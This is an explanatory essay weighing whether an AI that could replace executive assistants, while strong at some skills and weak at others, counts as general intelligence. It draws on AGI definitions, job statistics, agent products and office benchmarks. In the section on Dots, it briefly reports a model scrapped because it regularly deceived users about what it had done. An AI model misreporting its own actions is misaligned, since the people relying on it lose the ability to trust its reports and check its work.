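# Whether an AI that replaces executive assistants, but is uneven across skills, counts as general intelligence

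## The question and the terms it turns on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly the breadth of ability that a person has, but researchers disagree about where the threshold lies. Suppose an AI system does the work of an executive assistant, the person who runs a senior manager's mail, diary and travel, so well that firms stop hiring executive assistants, yet it is far better than people at some skills and far worse at others. For example, it drafts a letter in four languages within seconds, but cannot tell from a floor plan whether twelve chairs will fit round a table. The variety of the job is a reason to call the system AGI, but its weaknesses are large enough to count against doing so. The answer depends on how a definition weighs breadth against depth, and on whether taking over one varied job shows general ability at all.

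Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) caught on among researchers who thought their field had narrowed in the late 1990s and early 2000s. They had in mind projects such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, and wanted a name for the older goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, regards the name as disparaging to everyone else's research and points out that many of the "narrow" projects later helped the field advance. The goal has since shrunk. Robots kept failing at physical tasks such as doing laundry and turning doorknobs, and common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then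 whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection, which includes much of an executive assistant's work.

How much of that a system must do, and how well, is still disputed. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A forum post, *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, argues for the average person as the standard, because doing anything any human can do would take the abilities of a genius, and almost nobody would qualify. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* treats AGI as a spectrum rather than a single threshold.

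Narrow AI is at the other end. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes it as AI trained for a specific task or family of tasks. One example is software that reads a photographed receipt and fills in the date, amount and vendor. Even if this software never makes a mistake, it cannot help when two meetings clash.

Breadth is the number of different kinds of task that a system can do acceptably. Software that handles receipts, diary clashes and travel bookings has more breadth than software that only reads receipts, even if it handles receipts slightly worse. Depth is how well a system does one kind of task, measured against people. A system has depth at minute-taking if it can produce minutes of a three-hour board meeting that the chair signs without a correction. The floor is a system's level at its weakest relevant ability. An assistant that writes superb letters but books one flight in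 five for the wrong day has a low floor, since most executives would care about the flights. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar view of general intelligence, arguing that AGI depends on being as robust as the average person on questions that people find conceptually simple but that need web browsing, tools and several steps of reasoning. People got 92% of its 466 questions for AI assistants right, and GPT-4 with plugins got 15%, when language models were already beating people on some professional tasks in law and chemistry.

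A system with some very strong and some very weak abilities has an uneven profile. Many writers call this "jagged", and the term "jagged intelligence" comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI. *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) describes a software engineer who told several leading chatbots that his car needed to go to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk. Only months earlier, AI systems had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Specific gaps like this tend to close, and Metz reports that many of those Karpathy listed have gone. Unevenness matters here because human abilities, as Karpathy observed, are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood. An employer who sees a person do one demanding job well can therefore guess a good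 deal about what else that person could do, but the same guess about an uneven system may be wrong.

### Three senses of "replaces"

To say that an AI system replaces executive assistants can mean three different things, and they can come apart.

In the headcount sense, AI replaces executive assistants when firms employ fewer of them. This can happen even if no system could do the job alone. A firm might have four executives share one assistant, with software and the executives doing the rest of the work. A firm can also keep its assistants long after it could have done without them. Nils Nilsson, an early leader in AI research, faced this problem with his 2005 "employment test", which requires AI programs to be able to perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013), Nilsson went on to say that the test should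 consider whether machines *could* automate the jobs, not whether anyone had done so, partly because many jobs would disappear anyway, as the making of buggy whips did.

In the task sense of "replace," the system does tasks that assistants used to do. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Metz that most jobs involve many tasks, only some of which will be automated, and that the worker may then have time for bigger things. The pocket calculator could add much faster than any accountant, but it did not replace accountants.

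The whole-post sense is much more demanding, because the system must be able to take over any given assistant's job and do everything that person does. That includes the job of someone who has worked for the same chief executive for twelve years and knows which two directors must not sit together. *AGI considered harmful*, another forum post, adds a useful condition in its version, which concerns paralegals, journalists and research assistants. The system should get only as much input and supervision as a person in the role would. Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI, gave a small example in June 2025 of the difference between doing a task and doing a whole job. He found that Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus could rewrite his automatic transcripts, but he still hired a person to do it because the model could not learn his preferences and improve.

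### A job as a test and a job as a definition

According to the blog post *Beyond the Turing Test*, the key question about AI has changed from whether it can think to whether it can "hold down a job". There are two ways to use a job to answer the older question, and they need different arguments.

If doing an executive assistant's job is used as a test, success is evidence of general intelligence, just as a typing test gives an employer evidence about an applicant without measuring everything that makes a good assistant. Such evidence can mislead. *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (2021) reviews proposed tests, such as making coffee in a stranger's house or understanding a story, and concludes that success would indicate intelligence but not necessarily general intelligence. MIRI gives the example of an AI scientist in the 1960s, who might well have thought that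 a car able to drive itself through traffic would mark the arrival of AGI. Google later built such a car without achieving general intelligence, partly by mapping almost every road and parking lot in the country beforehand with high precision, a step the scientist might not have imagined. Mitchell makes the same complaint to Scientific American about giving machines the bar exam, since a machine with a person's score cannot necessarily do what that person could do.

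When doing the job is used as a definition of generality, an AI that does the job is general, and nothing further needs to be shown. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) calls this the pragmatic approach and uses Nilsson's version as its model, in which an AI has human-level general intelligence once it makes people obsolete in most of the practical things they do. In *Functional vs. Technical AGI*, Miessler (2025) keeps both ideas but names them separately. Functional AGI can replace a knowledge worker from 2022, while technical AGI can generalise what it knows to challenges it has never seen. Miessler expects functional AGI to come first and thinks it matters more.

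Miessler's definition is unusual in requiring an AI to replace only one kind of worker. Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. The sample list reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* has 22 jobs. Some overlap with an executive assistant's work, such as receptionist, meeting planner and proofreader, but the list also includes dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* takes to mean that you would prefer to hire the AI for almost any job. Under definitions like these, replacing workers in one occupation can count towards general intelligence but is not enough on its own.

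A critic can refute a test for general intelligence with a system that passes it but is plainly narrow. If the criterion is offered as a definition, its defender can reply that the system is general after all, so the critic must argue that the definition picks out the wrong thing.

### The example assistant

Applying all the definitions to the same system makes them easier to compare. The example used here is a hypothetical AI assistant, in the sense used by *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). It is an artificial agent that takes requests in ordinary language and plans and carries out sequences of actions for its user. Its profile follows the format of *A Definition of AGI*, which scores ten broad abilities from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of a well-educated adult.

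| Ability | Score |
|---|---|
| Eight of the ten abilities | 0.95 each |
| Visual reasoning | 0.30 |
| Forming new long-term memories | 0.10 |

The AI handles mail, diary, travel, minutes and expenses as well as an experienced assistant, and firms that have it no longer hire assistants. It therefore replaces them in the headcount sense and, for those five duties, in the task sense. Whether it replaces them in the whole-post sense depends on what else assistants do. Scores are capped at 1, so they don't reflect how far it outperforms people at some things, such as reading a year of correspondence in a few minutes.

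The assistant works around its poor memory by keeping written notes. On Monday the executive mentions that she refuses to change planes in Frankfurt, and the assistant writes this in a file. On Thursday, before booking a flight, it finds the note and chooses a direct route. The system itself has not changed between the two days, so without the file it would have no more information about the job on Thursday than on the day it was installed.

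There is serious doubt about whether notes could ever substitute for learning on the job. Patel compares the method to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake, and handing written instructions to the next student, who must then play Charlie Parker without any practice. He had also watched Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, undo improvements he had worked out with it, because its summary of the session left out the reason for them. In a reply to the essay, Ryan Greenblatt argued that the gap with human learning is more one of degree. AI systems learn less from each correction and are worse at judging their own work, but they are improving at both. He added that many useful tasks are limited by something other than learning on the job. Notes are probably enough for some of an assistant's work but not all of it. They can record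 that an executive dislikes Frankfurt, but they may not convey how to tell when the executive's "fine" means "no". The example assumes that notes are good enough for the five duties.

The forum post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* defines "strong AGI" as a system that can do everything the average person can do on a computer, and "weak AGI" as one that reasons at a human level but might lack long-term memory or perception. The example assistant closely fits the weak definition but does not meet the strong one. Ethan Mollick's phrase "jagged AGI", which Willison (2025) quotes, is another attempt to name systems of roughly this kind.

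A commenter on *2022 was the year AGI arrived (Just don't call it that)* asked how much worse ChatGPT, combined with a programming system and an image generator, would be than an executive assistant hired through an online service. The reply was that the combination might beat human workers at some tasks or jobs but not at others.

### Two intuitions

Many people's first reaction to the example assistant is that nothing could do so varied a job without general ability. This view can draw on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where Patel (2025) argues that no predefined set of skills can automate "even a single job", because workers do a hundred things a day that need judgement, awareness of the situation and skills picked up on the job, and those things change daily. He describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of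 immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there told her that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, since people are valuable precisely because nobody has to build a training loop for every small part of their job.

Patel was arguing that the AI of late 2025 was still well short of AGI. But his premise, that no fixed set of skills is enough for a job, also implies that a system that really does the job must have something more. The obvious candidate is an ability to deal with what it has not met before, such as an airline strike or new expenses software that arrives without a manual.

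The premise is an empirical assumption, though, and similar assumptions have been wrong. A commenter on *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* recalls that people once expected that a system with the range of the GPT models would necessarily be able to do the other things people do on a computer, which turned out to be false. Patel admits that if he had seen Gemini 3, Google's model of late 2025, in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. In both cases, the mistake was to infer other abilities from an impressive range of skills. Someone who infers general ability from an AI's ability to do a whole job has better evidence, but is making the same kind of inference.

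The opposite intuition is that a collection of trained skills is not general intelligence, however many firms buy it. François Chollet, an AI researcher known for his tests of machine reasoning, told Metz that what current AI has "is a lot of different skills." In 2013, MIRI described a hypothetical "Kludge AI", built by joining the best narrow programs together, that would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most, and would not be general. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, argued on Patel's podcast that even if progress stalled and the models had no general intelligence, data on white-collar tasks is so valuable and so easy to collect that those tasks should be automated within five years. Patel disagreed, and estimated that under a complete stall less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would be lost.

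Unevenness alone doesn't justify this second intuition, because people are uneven too. MIRI concedes that a typical person does most things poorly or passably and stands out at only a handful. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, goes further and tells Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence in people or machines, because different problems need different abilities. If she is right, the human assistant is also a bundle of separate abilities. MIRI gives another reason for excluding the Kludge AI: it would not necessarily be able to solve fairly arbitrary problems in fairly arbitrary surroundings, or apply what it learned in one domain to another.

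That is where the two sides disagree about the example assistant. Its work on the five duties does not settle the matter, because its makers may have trained it for those duties. An office manager could learn more by giving it a sixth, such as organising a move to another building, and watching whether it works out what to do or fails until someone trains it. Even a success would be hard to interpret, because the assistant scores only 0.10 for new memories and would begin a second office move with little more than its notes from the first.

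## What executive assistants do, and what software has replaced

The example assistant handles mail, diary, travel, minutes and expenses. These five duties cover about a third of the 23 tasks listed in O*NET OnLine's *Executive Secretaries and Executive Administrative Assistants*, the entry for the occupation in a US government database of jobs. The other tasks include deciding which visitors may see whom, arranging the catering for a board lunch, training junior clerks, processing payroll and meeting outside groups on the executive's behalf. The list doesn't show how long each task takes, so the five duties could still fill most of a week.

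The entry also reports that 73% of survey respondents said they had a lot of freedom to decide their own tasks and priorities, and 80% said they had constant contact with other people. Yet 47% said that repeating the same tasks was extremely important to the job. A senior executive assistant at JPMorgan told Roadtrip Nation, a careers organisation, that there is never really a typical day. This variety makes people suspect that only general ability could do the job, but some of it comes down to rules that an assistant could write on a sheet of paper for her replacement.

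| Part of the job | What she could write down | What she would struggle to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Which enquiries get the standard reply | Which dull-looking letter the executive must see today |
| Diary | Working hours, time zones, gaps between meetings | Whose meeting can move when two clash |
| Travel | Fare limits, airlines, seats | Whether a stranded traveller would rather wait or come home |
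| Minutes | Layout, attendance, decisions | Which angry remark to leave out |
| Gatekeeping | Names that always or never get through | How to put off an investor without offending him |
| Relationships | Job titles, birthdays, past meetings | Which directors have stopped trusting each other |

Ordinary office software can follow the rules in the middle column once somebody has typed them in. Language models can also learn unstated habits from examples, such as how curt an executive likes her refusals to be. But they cannot use information that was never recorded. A human assistant, by contrast, may find the finance director a slot this afternoon because she saw him clearing his desk last night.

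An AI system that replaced an executive assistant would also need the executive's trust. A reader of the economics newsletter Noahpinion recalled a property investment company of the 1980s and early 1990s where about a dozen senior vice presidents each had an executive secretary. By the reader's account, these women supervised the clerical staff, but their discretion mattered most. An AI system might be just as discreet and still fail at this part of the job if the vice presidents did not trust it, because they would stop telling it things and it would then lack the information to judge whom to put off.

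How much this matters depends on the executive's rank. Another Noahpinion reader, a former middle manager who shared an assistant, valued her help with expense reports, offsite meetings and difficult calendar changes, but booked travel without her and never confided in her. A system could take over that assistant's job entirely and still be unable to replace a chief executive's assistant.

### Fewer secretaries, before and after chatbots

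The United States had about 3.5 million secretaries and administrative assistants in 2004 and 2.1 million in 2024, although the workforce as a whole grew, according to the Associated Press report *The CEO who vowed to ‘fire anyone who doesn’t use AI’* (Savage, 2026). Those figures come from a survey of households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' careers handbook, which counts jobs instead of people, shows a smaller decline, from 4.1 million in 2002 (*Secretaries and Administrative Assistants*, 2004–05 edition) to 3.45 million in 2024 (a later edition of the same page).

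| What the figure counts | Early 2000s | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, from the household survey | 3.5 million (2004) | 2.1 million | −40% |
| Jobs, from the handbook | 4.1 million (2002) | 3.45 million | −16% |
| Jobs, leaving out medical secretaries | 3.77 million (2002) | 2.60 million | −31% |

Medical secretaries account for much of the disagreement between the handbook and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey. The handbook lists 850,000 of them in 2024, while the survey lists 85,000. For executive assistants, the figures are 502,800 and 234,000. This gap is too wide for second jobs to explain, and probably reflects differences in how people and employers describe the same work. Official figures therefore don't establish the number of executive assistants in the country even to within a factor of two. The handbook also can't show how far that number has fallen,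 because its 2002 figure of 1,526,000 seems to include many ordinary administrative assistants.

Most of this decline came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Emily Rolen, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, told Savage that technologies that make office workers more productive had been limiting demand for them for some time. The report's examples are word processing, speech-to-text transcription and scheduling tools. The bureau had already described this process in its 2004–05 handbook. As managers began to type their own letters and enter their own data, each secretary had time to support more of them, and having one secretary per manager became less common. According to one Noahpinion reader, firms have since drastically cut the role for middle managers, but most top executives still have an assistant.

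It is hard to tell whether chatbots have sped up the decline. Excluding medical secretaries, the handbook's figures imply an average loss of about 1.7% of jobs a year between 2002 and 2024. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* covers 18 occupations that the bureau had flagged as exposed to AI. Excluding medical secretaries, employment in the other 17 fell by 1.6% in the year to May 2025, while overall employment rose by 0.8%. Some types of secretary had among the largest losses, but the 1.6% figure also includes customer service representatives and salespeople, so it does not show whether secretaries' jobs were disappearing faster than before.

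The decline before chatbots shows that narrow tools can shrink an occupation. Nobody thinks that word processors or shared calendars have general intelligence, yet such tools helped to remove more than a million posts. If firms employ fewer assistants after buying an AI system, that alone does not show that the system is general. Even a fall to zero would be ambiguous, because managers could take over whatever the software could not do, as they did with typing.

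Forecasts for secretaries have become more pessimistic. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* projected that general secretaries would lose 114,100 jobs, or 6%, between 2025 and 2035, up from a loss of 30,800 projected a year earlier for 2024 to 2034. The accompanying release, *Employment Projections* (2026), projects that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs, more than any other major group, partly because of AI tools. The bureau assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster. Its projections have also been wrong without such a speedup. In 2012 it expected secretaries' jobs to grow by 12% between 2010 and 2020, from 4.01 million, but by 2024 there were over half a million fewer than in 2010.

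Researchers also rate occupations by their "exposure" to AI, commonly by judging whether a language model could cut the time each task takes by at least half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines several such ratings and cautions that the result is not an estimate of how many workers AI will replace. The underlying ratings treat a job's tasks as independent and ignore bottlenecks. For example, an assistant who drafts letters in half the time may still be needed all day to answer the phone.

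*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution study, combined workers' exposure to AI with a measure of how well they could cope with losing their jobs, based on their savings, age, local job market and transferable skills. It found 6.1 million workers with high exposure and little capacity to adapt. Most of them work in clerical and administrative jobs, and 86% are women. The working paper behind the study, *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026), stresses that exposure means possible changes to tasks and that only some of those changes will lead to job losses.

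Brookings cites limited transferable skills as one reason clerical workers are vulnerable, which seems to conflict with the idea that such a varied job must draw on general ability. But its measure of these skills gives more weight to the ones that growing occupations use, so even a versatile secretary can score badly because the jobs most like hers are shrinking too.

### The assistant at Sequel.io

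Oana Manolache, founder and chief executive of the webinar company Sequel.io, wrote on LinkedIn in 2025, "I will fire anyone who doesn't use AI." But she told Savage that AI could not replace her own executive assistant, Stephanie Martinez.

Martinez works remotely from El Salvador through Viva Talent, a firm that trains assistants from Latin America and matches them mostly with US technology companies. She uses AI for note-taking and meeting preparation, which leaves her time for what Manolache calls the "human work": building connections within the team, making judgement calls, and understanding executives' relationships well enough to write to each person appropriately. Martinez also manages most of the company's invoices and billing. When the company wanted more customer reviews on a software review site, she had AI search all its communications with customers, pick out good candidates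 and draft emails to them. Manolache said this would have taken Martinez very long without AI. Manolache thinks AI might replace the "traditional" assistant, but that it does not replace what executive assistants do now that the role has evolved.

This is one employer's opinion of one valued colleague, and the review project can support either side. AI did the searching, the drafting and much of the choosing, but Martinez saw that the company's old correspondence could solve a marketing problem that wasn't obviously hers. That may have taken her ten minutes, but the example assistant would have to do the same sort of thing if given an unfamiliar sixth duty.

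The case also shows that the American figures can fall when firms move jobs abroad, even if nothing is automated. A survey of US households does not count an assistant in El Salvador.

### Whether the target moves

Deanna Danger, who assists the chief information officer at Vanderbilt University, described the same shift to Savage. She has set up Copilot and ChatGPT to take notes in meetings, so she now takes part in the meetings instead. If assistants who hand over a duty fill the time with other work, what counts as replacing them keeps changing. An AI system could take over one duty after another for decades and never replace an assistant, because the job would always consist largely of duties that AI had not yet taken over.

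A critic of AI could use changes in the job to deny forever that a system had done it. Fixing the job at a particular date prevents that, but the difficulty of the test then depends heavily on the date. A word processor, an answering machine and a shared calendar could do a good part of what a secretary did in 1975, but they are three narrow tools. Miessler's test, whether AI can replace a knowledge worker from 2022, is much harder to pass, partly because office software had already taken over much of the easy work by then.

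The usual reply to Manolache is that AI will take over the remaining duties next. There is some historical support for this. In its 2004–05 handbook, the Bureau of Labor Statistics argued that secretaries would keep a key role because technology could not substitute for the tact needed to plan conferences, work with clients and instruct staff. Manolache defends human assistants in much the same way more than twenty years later, but the assistant she describes now has software to help prepare for meetings.

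New duties have not kept the number of jobs from falling either, since a job can become more demanding while most firms need fewer people to do it. In 2008 the Bureau of Labor Statistics predicted strong growth for secretaries, partly because they were taking on tasks that other professionals used to do. Secretaries did take on such tasks, but employment fell anyway.

However, the reply assumes that people do the remaining work only because machines cannot, and some duties may stay with people for other reasons. A visitor may want a person to greet him, and a chief executive may want someone she can hold responsible when a confidential letter goes astray. An AI system that was not given the job for those reasons would be no less general, but if it could not work out which of two quarrelling directors to telephone first, that would be a gap in its abilities. Manolache's list of human work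 includes both kinds of duty, since building team connectivity may depend on being a person in a way that making judgement calls does not.

### Dots and Muse

Two large companies began selling or giving away personal agents in September 2026. Meta announced Muse on September 8. Muse can send emails, book travel, sell a car and make payments for its user (Revell, 2026, *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*). *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) compares it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a user's email, calendar or health information on command. Each user gets a separate virtual machine (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*).

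Three weeks later, OpenAI introduced agents called Dots, and on December 2 it extended them to its cheaper Plus subscription. A Dot keeps working after the user closes the app. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a $300 price drop on a television its user bought a few weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. Dots can sign in to websites through a password manager, but they need the user's approval to buy anything (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Human assistants have their own email addresses and can help during meetings from their first day. OpenAI plans to give Dots email addresses and is still working on help during live meetings (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

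*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises the journalist Casey Newton's account of giving a Dot typical executive assistant work before the launch. The Dot declined a radio request that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer about a new holiday policy and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped with a form for an insurance broker by finding the lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents. Combining those sources goes well beyond what a scheduling tool can do. But Newton's testing was limited, and a short trial cannot show how often a Dot would wrongly decline an invitation over a year.

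Executives also need to trust an assistant to report truthfully what it has done, which is more basic than trusting its discretion. If an executive has to check the outbox to confirm that a message was sent, she has not handed over the task. According to the same report, OpenAI said the day before the launch that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as much better aligned.

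There is no good evidence yet that either product displaces assistants. The May 2025 job count predates both by more than a year. Unemployment among office and administrative workers had risen from 3.6% to 4% in the year before Savage wrote in July 2026, but that was also before the launches, and the rate was still below the national one. Many users of these agents have probably never had an assistant. A Dot that searches for apartments or pursues a refund does work its user would otherwise have done alone or not at all. The middle managers who lost their assistants years ago may gain the most from it, and that would not affect the employment figures.

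### Posts shaped for people

An AI system may also be able to do work that firms never give it. In *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, written when GPT-4o was a leading model, the essayist Gwern attributes this to "human-shaped holes" in firms. Firms designed their procedures for somebody who remembers last month, overhears conversations and can walk down the corridor to ask questions, because people were the only general workers they could get. An equally intelligent worker without those advantages may be of little use until the firm reorganises, which established departments often resist. Steam power and the internet also took a long time to have their full effect.

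Gwern proposes telling this problem from a lack of intelligence by asking whether you could hand the task to a person who worked for free, by email, with no memory of you. If you could not, the obstacle is not the AI's lack of intelligence. One suggested experiment is hiring a remote executive assistant, which can be surprisingly hard to do well. Some agencies make clients fill in forms and take a short course on using an assistant before they will supply one. The amount of work people hand to AI is therefore a poor measure of what it can do. Gwern adds that a model might seem useless to someone until it can replace that person outright.

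This weakens any argument that uses the survival of assistants' jobs as evidence of AI's limits. Martinez still having her job shows only that nobody has replaced her under present arrangements. But a defender of AI could use the same reasoning to blame every failure on the way the office works. Executive assistants offer a way to test that excuse. Their executives have already learned to delegate, so the answer to Gwern's first question, whether a person could usefully do the work, is clearly yes. The test is to give an AI system the same accounts, meetings and time to settle in as an assistant. O*NET OnLine puts the usual training for the job at one or two years. If the system still could not decide whose meeting to move after that, the way the office works would be an unlikely explanation.

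## AI agents tested on office work

Testing an AI system in a real assistant's job would be slow, and its mistakes would affect real clients, so researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In the benchmarks closest to an assistant's job, an AI agent works in a simulated office with an inbox, a diary and some files. The best agents of 2026 complete 98% of the tasks in one such test and little more than 60% in another, so a score means little without details of the test.

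### Mail, diary and files

*WorkBench* (2024) gives an agent five databases: a calendar, an inbox, a customer list, a project board and website statistics. The agent receives an instruction, such as to move a meeting, and passes if the databases end up in the one correct state. It can take any steps to get there and correct its own mistakes. In March 2024 the best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 43% of the 690 tasks.

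*WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports results from running the test again on 24 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of the tasks. Some of the rise over earlier scores comes from repairs to the test, which had marked some correct work as wrong. Under the same conditions, GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the repaired one, so it is fairer to compare Claude's score with GPT-4's 57%. The paper gives no human score.

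Styles and Miller also counted harmful side effects, such as an email to the wrong person. These fell from 26% of tasks with GPT-4 to 1.9% with Fable 5. Fable 5 failed only about 16 tasks, but in about 13 of them it did some damage that somebody would have to put right. This points against their conclusion that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways.

The mistakes that remain are often simple. One agent was told to book a meeting with Dmitri if he had overdue tasks. He had two tasks due that day but none overdue, and the agent still booked the meeting. In other cases, an agent received five search results and assumed there were no more, although the tool's description gives five as the limit.

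A real office would probably be harder, because real inboxes contain thousands of old messages and spam. The tasks and answers have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training. The 690 tasks come from only 69 templates, which makes the test less varied than its size suggests.

Real instructions are also less complete than WorkBench's. *OdysseyBench* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) has 602 tasks whose details are scattered through at least five days of conversation between a user and an assistant. The agent has to find these details and then work across Word, Excel, PDF, email and calendar files. It passes a task only if the result meets every criterion. OpenAI's o3 did best, passing 56% of one half of the tasks and 61% of the other. Two people who tried a sample from the second half passed 91%.

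These scores date from August 2025 and are a poor guide to how well today's models perform, but the tendency to do worse on tasks that need more applications may last longer. In the first half, o3 passed 73% of tasks that needed one application but only 30% of those that needed three. In the second half, its pass rate fell less, from 68% to 59%, while the people passed at least 90% however many applications a task needed.

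OdysseyBench is also relevant to the example assistant, which relies on written notes instead of memory. The researchers gave an older model, GPT-4o, different records of the same conversations. In the second half of the test, it passed 52% of tasks with the full text, 56% with summaries about a fifth as long, and 15% with only five remarks picked out by a search. In the first half, it did about equally well with summaries and full text. Good notes can therefore match a complete record, at least over five days. But conversations in the second half averaged roughly 4,000 words, far less than an assistant hears in twelve years with the same chief executive.

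*OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) covers seven business functions, including administration, finance and legal affairs. The paper appeared in November 2026, ahead of a 2027 conference. The test contains 420 requests, written in Chinese, about an invented company with 75 employees. To pass, an agent must leave the company's records in the right state and give the right answer, which another AI model judges. The Chinese model Kimi K3 scored highest, at 76.4%.

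The median score across 124 combinations of model and software fell from 84% for a single direct request to 72% when one step depended on the result of another, and to 57% for longer tasks that combined elements such as conditions, filtering and checks. Liu and colleagues report no human score. The ten models whose results they break down are all Chinese, so the leading American models might score above 76.4%.

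The lowest current scores come from *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), the test closest to what people ask of a personal assistant. Its 100 tasks are based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to AI assistants. Each task starts in a workspace that typically has nearly 200 files, some of them out of date or contradictory. An attempt passes only if it meets every requirement, including safety requirements such as keeping private information out of a reply. GPT-6 Astra had the best average, passing 62.5% of attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 66.4% at its highest effort setting.

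Strict marking explains part of the gap between ShellBench and WorkBench. One ShellBench task is to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows one bistro as open, but an email mentions a private party there that evening. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant but only 220 passed, mostly because the failed attempts did not name the files behind the decision. Many executives would not mind that omission, but they would mind the failures in another task, where 646 of 846 attempts produced a plan that did not properly account for collecting a child from school.

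### Freelance projects and professional tasks

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. Each has a brief, input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took over 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

An agent gets the brief and the files and must produce the finished work. Three evaluators compare it with the freelancer's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work and missing parts in 36%, and in one case an agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes.

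Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%, according to the same source.

The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, product design, game development, animation, audio production and data analysis. Some resemble an assistant's work, such as writing a report or collecting data from websites, and the index includes administration. Others, such as modelling a house in 3D or separating a singer's voice from the backing track, are not things an assistant usually does. Mazeika and colleagues also left out any project that required contact with the client or work in a team, and that kind of contact takes up much of an assistant's day.

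A high or low score on the index is therefore weak evidence of whether an AI can do an assistant's job. The example assistant could do its five duties perfectly and still score badly, because its visual reasoning is only 0.30 and many projects depend on checking plans, images or video. An agent that passed every design project would also not have shown that it could decide whose meeting to move.

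People score 100% on the index by definition, because a professional's work is the standard. But no one person did all the projects. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers, and an architect among them would presumably have failed most of the audio work. An agent that completes 41% of projects this varied probably has more breadth, within this kind of work, than any individual. If so, an agent can score far below 100% and still be very general.

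*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has shorter tasks and much higher scores. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years' experience on average. According to Mazeika and colleagues, they include writing, web search and administrative work. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in its essay *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) that GPT-5.2 matched the experts soon after the test came out.

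| Test | Best score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| WorkBench, June 2026 | 97.7% | Not reported |
| OdysseyBench, August 2025 | 56% and 61% on its two halves | 91% on a sample of the second half |
| OfficePrism, November 2026 | 76.4% | Not reported |
| ShellBench, December 2026 | 62.5%, or 66.4% at highest effort | Not reported |
| Remote Labor Index, November 2026 | 41.3% | 100% by definition |
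| GDPval, by February 2026 | Level with experts | Experts are the standard |

The middle column is hard to interpret because the last column has gaps. A pass rate of 62.5% on ShellBench would be poor if experienced human assistants passed 95%, but it might be good if they forgot to name their sources as often as the agents did.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

An executive also needs to know whether an agent that does a task correctly once will do it correctly again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. To pass a family under the strictest rule, a model must answer each variant correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

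The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Under the strict rule, they passed 86% of the families on average, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92%.

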